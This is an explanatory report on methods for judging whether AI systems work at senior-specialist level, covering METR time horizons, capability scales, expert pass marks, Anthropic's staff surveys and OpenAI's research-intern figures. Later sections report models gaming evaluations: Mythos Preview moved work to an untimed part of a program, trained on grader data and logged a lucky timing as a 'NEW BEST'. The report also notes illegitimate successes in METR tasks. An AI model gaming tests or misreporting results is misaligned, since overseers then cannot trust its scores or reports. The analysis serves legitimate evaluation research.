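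The assessor can convert a win rate into a rank with fewer assumptions by having the graders compare senior accountants with junior ones on the same files. If the seniors win 65 percent of the time, a system that wins about 65 percent against the same juniors has matched the seniors on this measure. If the seniors win only 52 percent, the files barely distinguish them from juniors.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

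To calculate a time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The time horizon is the *t* at which the curve reaches the chosen success rate.

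Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours at 50 percent success, and β is 0.6. At 80 percent success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter, or about a fifth as long.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 40 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | About 1.6 hours |
| 95% | About 16 minutes |

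All four rows describe the same model. A company could advertise that the model sometimes finishes a week's work, while a firm that can tolerate at most one failure in 20 would trust it with only 15 minutes of work.

The drop can be steeper in practice. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon at 80 percent is four to ten times shorter than at 50 percent, depending on the model. METR's risk report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and 1.5 hours for 80 percent. METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99 percent, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

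A system with a 50 percent success rate across a set of tasks can succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is better for an employer than the average suggests, because the employer may be able to learn which jobs the system does dependably and give it only those.

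### How far to trust the hours

The estimates became much less precise in 2026 because METR's tasks had become almost too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that few of the tasks were very long and that METR had often estimated the human times for the long ones instead of measuring them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

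METR introduced longer tasks in November. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and their horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. In January, Cotra gave only a 20 percent chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year.

Choices in the analysis also change the horizons. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistics had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, as expected if leaving out failures makes hard tasks look short. If all the human times were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people's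 times, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period also stayed at about 196 days. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. That is reassuring for forecasters, but a claim that a system has reached some level depends on the horizon itself, which is less certain than the doubling time.

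Cheating can also inflate automatic scores. In METR's May report, reviewers found that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, according to Metavert.

### Why a long task is not always a senior task

METR uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this proxy on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

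The length of a software task generally predicts how hard it is for AI, but not necessarily how senior a person has to be to do it. Sorting three years of a client's receipts may take a trainee a 40-hour week, while deciding whether to drop a client who seems to be hiding income may take a partner 20 minutes. Measured by time, the trainee's task is 120 times as hard as the partner's.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. The people METR times have an average of about five years' experience, but they start each task with little or no background on it. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An accountant who has advised a company for ten years might do in one hour what takes a newcomer eight, so a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what the accountant does in a day.

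METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

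METR (2026) had found a similar split in June, when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, and experienced researchers are paid largely to get these choices right.

A time horizon is therefore more useful for rejecting a claim of seniority than for establishing one. If senior accountants' cases usually take two days and a system's horizon for such work is an hour, the claim fails. If the horizon is a month, the assessor still has to check whether the system can do the 20-minute task.

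### One scale for people, models and tests

Item response theory is a statistical method that places test takers and questions on one scale. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, the method estimates the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the question's properties, such as difficulty. It can then compare two test takers who answered different questions, as long as enough others answered both sets. METR's curve is based on a similar method, but uses the time humans take to complete a task in place of estimated difficulty.

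Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to whole benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and gives 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. Each benchmark's slope determines how sharply its scores rise with capability. Since only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

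The method can compare models that never took the same test, and it keeps working when old benchmarks saturate. But a capability score of 2.65 means little to an employer looking for an accountant. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to solve this by adding published test scores for groups of people to the same data, treating each group as a model.

| Group or model | Capability | Score on an invented test with difficulty 2 and slope 2 |
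|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 5% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 28% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 | 83% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 87% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 99% |

The order looks sensible, but the data behind it are very limited. Two of the three scores for domain experts are the 81 and 70 percent from GPQA Diamond, and the committee has only two scores. One is the share of problems in a mathematics benchmark that several teams solved between them. The other, from a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, which isn't a test score.

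The forecast that AI will reach this level by October 2027 depends on how well the two top performers did on two tests. One is a mathematics medallist, and the other is a top player on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images.

### When average people outrank experts

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's method ranked the human groups in a sensible order only after the lab removed 8 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, from the set of 38. With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

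An example using the formula shows how this can happen. Suppose most models fail a simple test about pictures, so the method gives it a difficulty of 3, while a chemistry test that models find easier gets a difficulty of 2. Both have a slope of 1. Ordinary people score 95 percent on the pictures, so their estimated capability is 3 plus the natural logarithm of 95 ÷ 5, or 5.9. Chemists score 70 percent on the chemistry test, so theirs is 2 plus the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 30, or 2.8. The chemists would also have done well on the pictures, but their estimate doesn't reflect that because nobody gave them that test.

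Missing data therefore cause part of the problem. When the lab filled the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average people, although the average people still ranked higher than they should. The rest of the problem arises because "difficult" here means difficult for AI. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where objects are in a room, but models often solve the first and fail the second. This pattern is called an uneven ability profile: a system exceeds experts on some tasks and fails on others that people find easier.

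Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable if the claim covers only technical and scientific questions, and the lab is open about it. But the lab removed the benchmarks on which people and machines differ most. A senior specialist needs common sense as well as chemistry, so a scale that omits common sense can't show that a system works at that level.

Converting scores from one scale to another adds further error. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, and they estimate the horizon in minutes as e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58). This formula gives about two hours for the domain experts' score of 2.54 and more than 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, for the top performers' 4.53. But human experts can finish jobs that take longer than two hours. GPT-5 also has different scores on the original and extended scales,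 so the conversion would be rough even for a model. The formula describes how two kinds of scores are related in language models, and nothing suggests that the same relationship holds in people.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. The objection applies to "halfway between expert and top performer", because nobody has shown that each step on that scale represents an equal gain in ability. It is much safer to say only that one model ranks above another.

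### Ability profiles

Even the ranking can depend on the subject. Epoch AI publishes an index based on the Rosetta Stone method, with separate scores for some fields. Lee reports these scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record. A firm that chose its programming assistant by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at programming of the two. A single number still has some value. Ho and colleagues could predict models' scores on most well-covered benchmarks from one capability figure, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

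Reporting a percentage for each subject is only a partial remedy. If a model scores 90 percent in mathematics and 60 percent in law, it may be worse at law, or the law questions may have been harder. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) by rating the questions first. They had the language model GPT-4o use written rubrics to rate how much each question demands on more than a dozen dimensions, including verbal comprehension, attention and subject knowledge. GPT-4o also rated features that affect the score without reflecting the ability in question, such as the problem's length and how easy the answer is to guess.

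The next step is to measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand on one dimension rises. If the model answers nearly all questions at level 3, half of those at level 4 and hardly any at level 5, its ability on that dimension is about 4. Repeating this for every dimension gives a profile. Unlike a Rosetta Stone score, the profile doesn't change when somebody adds other models to the data. Zhou and colleagues also trained programs that use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, which is closer to what an employer needs to know than its average past score.

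The scales have no "senior" level. To judge whether a system works at that level, an assessor would have to rate the demands of senior specialists' work with the same rubrics and compare those ratings with the system's profile. The table shows how this might look for tax accounting, with invented categories and numbers.

| Ability | Level that senior tax work requires | System's level |
|---|---|---|
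| Specialist knowledge | 4 | 5 |
| Calculation | 3 | 5 |
| Following long documents | 4 | 4 |
| Noticing what is missing | 4 | 2 |
| Knowing when it may be wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The system is exactly at senior level when scores are averaged, but its profile falls short on two of the five abilities, and excellent calculation doesn't make up for overlooking a deadline.

Profiles have weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every list of dimensions reflects the culture of the people who draw it up. The method also works best on questions with a clear right answer. A profile measures abilities one at a time, whereas senior work usually needs several at once. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index did not meet the group's standard for its own employees.

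### Pass marks set by experts

Many professions that license people turn scores into a decision using the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just good enough. Each member estimates the chance that this candidate would succeed at each task. The average of the estimates is the pass mark.

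For a test of senior accountants, the panel would picture someone who only just deserves the title. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three panel members assess five tasks.

| Task | First member | Second member | Third member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a complicated return | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Answer a client's question about a house sale | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
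| Plan the transfer of a family business | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Find the errors in a junior's file | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Reply to a challenge from the tax authority | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Pass mark | 64% | 68% | 63% | 65% |

A system needs at least 65 percent to pass. If it scores 66, whether it passes depends on who sat on the panel, because the second member alone would have set the pass mark at 68. A larger panel reduces this uncertainty, just as a larger sample does for a human baseline.

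The method is useful for assessing claims about AI because it sets the level by what a senior person must be able to do, while a percentile shows only how many people the system beats. It also takes little time, since the panel estimates results instead of spending weeks doing the tasks.

Because the candidate is imaginary, the panel's estimates can be wrong. Experts may forget how hard a task was before they learned to do it, or set the mark too high to flatter their own profession. Mercor's experts, for example, overestimated how long its tasks would take. Panels therefore often revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at how real candidates did. An assessor of AI can do the same by having even five or six senior accountants take part of the test. If they average 50 percent and the pass mark is 65, the panel has set a standard that many senior accountants don't meet.

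Panels should set the pass mark before anyone sees the system's score. Otherwise the developer has a reason to argue for a lower mark, and professionals who fear for their jobs have a reason to argue for a higher one.

A total score can be more misleading for an AI system than for a person, because the system's abilities can be more uneven. A human candidate who scores 65 percent overall will usually be passable at most of the tasks, and the panel relies on that when it accepts a total. A system could reach the same total with perfect tax returns and hopeless replies to the tax authority. Separate pass marks for each duty stop a high score on one from hiding a low score on another. The hypothetical system that passed 90 percent of the tax returns and 20 percent of the disputes might meet the mark for returns but not for disputes, and the firm would then know to keep the disputes for its senior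 accountants.

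## Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Even if a system passes on every listed duty, the assessor may have forgotten to list some. The substitution test avoids this problem by covering the whole job. Suppose a researcher leaves and an AI system immediately takes over her accounts, files, messages and unfinished work. The system has replaced her if the team gets as much done over the following months as it did before, without hiring anyone or supervising the system more closely than it supervised her. Developers call this a "drop-in" replacement because the team doesn't have to reorganize its work around the system.

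A real trial would take months, and developers decide faster than that. Anthropic, for example, published its verdict on Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, 2026. Asking people who know both the job and the model is quicker. Anthropic did this twice in early 2026, after its task suite had stopped being informative.

### Forty hours of work in a task suite

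Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need to reach a certain score on each task in the suite. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April.

| Task | Score and equivalent human work | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a small piece of code run faster | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 190× (427× with an experimental scaffold) | 399× |
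| Forecast a time series | Error below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speed up the training of a language model | More than 4× = 4 to 8 hours | 34× | 52× |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score above 12 = 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Compiler task, complex tests | 90% = 40 hours | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that have one. The hours are a rough guide, though, because on the first task Opus 4.6 fell short of the 8-hour mark with the standard scaffold and passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental one. Anthropic also ran each test 30 times for Opus 4.6 and usually reported the best score, while an employer mostly gets a person's first attempt.

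Mythos Preview also found two ways to cheat that Anthropic hadn't seen in these tests before. In the training task, it moved the work to an untimed part of the program, and in the forecasting task, it trained on the data the grader would use. Anthropic left these runs out of the scores.

By February, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the thresholds, so the suite could no longer rule much out. Anthropic thought that measuring the model's effects on the company's own research might be cheaper and ultimately more accurate than building harder tasks, and described a staff survey as a first step.

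### Sixteen colleagues and five second thoughts

Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a newly hired, remote junior researcher, a level the company calls L4. The survey asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an L4 in their field within three months if its scaffold and tools were improved.

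Eleven of the 16 called this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with a person's help. Anthropic therefore contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then stated in the system card that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate entry-level research.

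Anthropic was sensible to check answers that contradicted each other, but it went back only to the people who had given high answers, so its follow-up could only lower the count. If five of the 16 people misread a question or changed their minds when asked again, some of the other eleven might also have misread a question, or might have changed their minds if asked. One of them could have been picturing a stricter standard than Anthropic intended, such as the work of an experienced researcher.

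Choosing respondents was also difficult. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, who know best what a model can do but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, some of whom may not have known the model well. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Their jobs differ, but a range that wide also suggests that some of them were guessing.

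Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the company's reliance on an employee survey. Anthropic called the case more tenuous than for any previous model. As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The decision therefore depended less on the survey.

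### METR's review

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied mainly on the survey to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument with access to the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR graded the problems it found by how much they weakened the argument.

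| Problem | METR's grade | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant | Add an answer such as "under 1 percent", or accept any percentage |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Also track other evidence, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research |
| The title and wording hinted at an expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
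| Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | None specific to this problem |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long |

The lowest answer matters a great deal when the conclusion is that a risk is very low. If all 16 people had believed the chance was 45 percent, they would have ticked the same box as 16 people who believed it was 1 percent, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence.

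The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level the model would reach if it crossed the threshold. According to the label above the main question, Anthropic wanted to understand capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who did expect them would have had to contradict that wording. METR thought this might lead people to understate the model's abilities, but could not measure by how much.

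Sixteen answers is a small sample, even if the question is perfect. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 staff at random and all had said no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as about 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. METR was right to treat the small sample as a less serious problem than poor judgement, which a larger sample wouldn't correct.

In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected to how Anthropic reported the result. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short, but Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one didn't answer directly. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic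 to correct the wording.

METR's other main objection was that a survey about replacing researchers could entirely miss AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction, research might move much faster, with many of the same dangers as full automation.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't.) METR's agreement in May doesn't fully vindicate the February decision, because no developer has evidence from months of public use when it releases a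 model.

### Eighteen colleagues and a lucky measurement

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as one had in February, but didn't hold one this time. It published the answers unchanged, which makes them more useful to an outsider.

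In a survey of so few people, chance could hide a large change in opinion. Assuming that no one was counted twice, five of 18 people thought replacement by Mythos Preview was at least as likely as not, compared with five of 16 in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, but its advantages may also have had little to do with what keeps a model from holding a job, or the two groups may have understood the question differently.

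The reasons staff gave are more informative than the count. They said both models had trouble managing a week-long task with the usual ambiguity and understanding the organisation's priorities. They also said both lacked "taste", which for Opus 4.6 included failing to find simple solutions. Staff said Opus 4.6 also struggled to revise its plans when it got new information and to keep track of large codebases. Their complaints about Mythos Preview included failing to check its work, not following instructions and poor "epistemics", roughly how well it forms and revises its beliefs.

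Some staff thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, because it sometimes finished a week's worth of L4 work in less than a day with some help from a person. But it couldn't organise such a week by itself. This is also why 40 hours in the task suite doesn't equal a working week in a job, where somebody has to decide what is worth doing and notice when the plan has failed.

These were weaknesses compared with an entry-level researcher. A senior researcher works with more ambiguity and sets some priorities. If the staff were right, neither model could have been working at a senior research level. Models have improved since April, and METR's November tests included week-long tasks, but the list is still a good guide to what a test of seniority should contain.

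Anthropic also published three examples of failures. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After it finished improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", in which it timed identical code repeatedly. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds. It then recorded a single run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although it had described its method as "same code, lucky measurement".

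That result was about two standard deviations faster than usual. If the timings follow a bell curve, about one run in 44 will be that fast by luck, so 160 runs should produce three or four. The model had not improved anything. It evidently understood what it was doing, so the failure was one of judgement rather than knowledge. A colleague who relied on the record would have had to find the problem themselves.

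People also pick out flattering results, so one example can't show that the model did this more often than they do. Anthropic used Claude to search internal reports of problems for examples and summarise them, and people then checked the results. It considers the examples representative and says several employees had worked on such faults for months. But it didn't report how often the faults occurred, or collect the mistakes its entry-level researchers made over the same period.

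The examples were meant to illustrate Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview could not replace researchers. The company's main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to doing so. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, reached this view by talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic argued that the basis for such a view is inherently difficult to show to others, because the model does very well on any task defined and checkable enough to serve as a formal test.

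The tests that outsiders can check no longer distinguish the model from a researcher, and the remaining differences show up in work that nobody scores. Experienced managers also judge colleagues on unscored work, often well, but their opinions rarely decide whether a company must take on new safety obligations. Nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement from one officer's opinion, either. Anthropic could have asked several senior people to write down separate judgements before discussing them, and published how much those judgements varied.

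### From one researcher to the whole staff

The survey about Mythos Preview asked about an entry-level job, although the threshold was by then replacing the whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic had raised the threshold as models came near it, but it also turned the old entry-level threshold into a separate one for models with enough access and independence to do serious harm. It considers several past models to have met that separate threshold already.

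Asking about entry-level staff can still rule out that a model could replace the whole staff, since a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace everybody. The answers are little help in judging how much a model speeds up research.

When Anthropic measures acceleration, it counts only gains caused by AI, not those from hiring people or buying computers. It also distinguishes how productive staff are from how fast overall progress is. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because testing promising ideas also takes a lot of computing power. Doubling the pace by raising productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

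In the first weeks, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. As in the February survey, the company checked favorable claims about the model but not those that might have understated its abilities. This time it acknowledged the bias.

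Anthropic also tracks capability with its own version of the Rosetta Stone index, which showed faster progress leading up to Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

The surveys became less prominent after April. The July card for Opus 5 has headings for the capability index, internal measures of acceleration and the task suite, but none for a staff survey. In August, according to Webull, Anthropic said in a new risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It lowered its confidence in that assessment because its task-based tests were saturating. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report also defined the risk thresholds more specifically. In September,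 Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. They are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He thinks such decisions are ultimately based on "vibes", but that most of them turn out well.

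The next day, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that the acceleration threshold was met. This is compatible with the card, since the card assessed one model and the filing looked ahead. The company had pointed out in April that a trend in capabilities reflects help from earlier models, while the threshold is supposed to give warning before a feedback loop gets far. Waiting until a doubling was certain would have defeated that purpose.

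The declaration is about the pace of research. Anthropic did not say that any model could replace its staff, or even one senior researcher.

### Rewriting the question

A company that wants to repeat the survey can keep the idea and change nearly everything else. The main question might read:

*A researcher at the level named below leaves your team tomorrow. The model takes over their accounts, files and unfinished work, and gets no more help than they did. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that over the next three months the team would do at least as much good work as it would have done with them?*

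This version of the question defines replacement, so fewer people should misinterpret it. Each person gives four percentages, answering for an entry-level and a senior researcher, first with the current model and then with the model after three months of modest improvements to its scaffold. This separates what people think the model can do now from what they expect it to do soon. An accounting firm could ask its partners the same question about a tax accountant.

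The table compares the rest of the design with the February survey. The numbers in the last column are suggestions.

| Part | February 2026 | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the safety level at stake | "Survey on working with the new model" |
| Respondents | 16 technical staff | 100 people, drawn at random from every research and engineering team |
| Experience with the model | Not described in detail | At least 20 hours, with the total and type of use reported |
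| Lowest answer | "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | 0 percent |
| Follow-up | The five people with higher answers | 20 people drawn at random, whatever they answered |
| Changed answers | Replace the first answers | Appear next to the first answers |
| Rule for the decision | None set beforehand | Replacement is ruled out only if the median is below 5 percent and at most 10 people answer 25 percent or more |

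Finding 100 respondents should be possible at a large developer. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI between February and April 2026.

Suppose the company asks about two models and gets these invented answers for an entry-level researcher:

| Chance of replacement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 70 people | 5 people |
| 1% to below 10% | 20 | 15 |
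| 10% to below 25% | 6 | 25 |
| 25% to below 50% | 2 | 53 |
| 50% or more | 2 | 2 |

On the February form, 98 of 100 people would have chosen "unlikely" for both models. On the new form, only Model A meets the rule. Model B's median is above 25 percent, so the company would have to look for other evidence or act as if the model might be able to do the job.

The percentages are useful only if respondents can predict how well the model will perform. To test this, the company can ask each respondent to estimate the chance that the model will finish each of ten jobs from the team's backlog without help, and then let it try. If a respondent gives every job an 80 percent chance and the model finishes five, that person is overestimating it by 30 points on this kind of work. The company could then report the main result for all respondents and separately for those whose predictions were most accurate.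 However, these jobs take days and the survey asks about a period of three months, so people who predict the jobs accurately may not be as accurate on the survey.

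## Checking the claim against real work

The jobs in a team's backlog weren't chosen to be easy to grade. They come with vague instructions, missing files and colleagues waiting for the result, and mistakes cost money. The work can also be held to a higher standard than in a test. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and reported that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

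Real work also shows how much supervision a system needs. Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff quotes a security engineer who called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea a very talented junior engineer might have. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. If a system frees up a junior's time but a senior has to spend hours checking its work, the employer may save less than expected.

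Workplace evidence also has weaknesses. METR (2026) notes that randomised trials are well controlled but very expensive, while records of everyday use are cheap to collect and cover far more kinds of task but typically suffer from selection effects. People give an AI system the tasks they expect it to do well, so its success rate on those tasks may be much higher than on the whole job.

### OpenAI's research intern

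In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and, by March 2028, an AI researcher with greater abilities (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

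That is far from a claim of senior-level ability, because someone else defines the task and directs the work. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so it would arguably cover both a system that finished one such task in ten and one that finished nine in ten.

The most widely reported figure was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI added up the running time of all its agents, including those started by other agents, and divided it by eight hours, so the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. Four agents that spend six hours on the same bug without fixing it add three agent-workdays to the total.

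Success rates are more informative. OpenAI published new ones on November 18, for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains, but even in October the agents completed only about a third of the longer tasks by themselves, and neither row covers tasks that take a few days. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The rates would rise if the models improved, but also if researchers learned to keep the tasks that agents tend to fail.

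The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents working without help succeeded at 79 percent of jobs watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. An employer would need a separate success rate for each duty, as in the hypothetical accounting test.

According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. This is relevant to a claim of senior-specialist level because a senior specialist is supposed to need little direction. But answering a quick question and rescuing a failed project both count as interventions, and OpenAI didn't publish how often its researchers help one another with work of the same length.

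To see what kind of work the agents did, OpenAI sorted their output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Token counts can understate planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes a sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines. Researchers may also have done the planning themselves without testing whether an agent could do it. Even so, the records contain little evidence that agents did this part of a senior researcher's job, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

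The report's best evidence that agents are replacing human help comes from the office hours that several teams used to hold for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers apparently preferred asking an agent to asking a colleague. Troubleshooting is only part of an engineer's job, but agents seem to have taken over this work, which people used to do for each other.

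The table separates the figures that bear on the agents' level from those that measure only how much OpenAI used them.

| Figure | What it measures | Use for judging the level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time | None |
| More than $600 of agent use a day by the median researcher | Computing, at list prices | None |
| A record number of experiments per person | Activity, at a time when computing power also grew | Very little |
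| 46 and 35 percent success without intervention | Completed tasks, by length | Good, if the mix of tasks stays the same |
| Interventions in more than half of the longer successes | Need for direction | Good, but lacks a human comparison |
| Minimal share of planning | Who does which work | Some |

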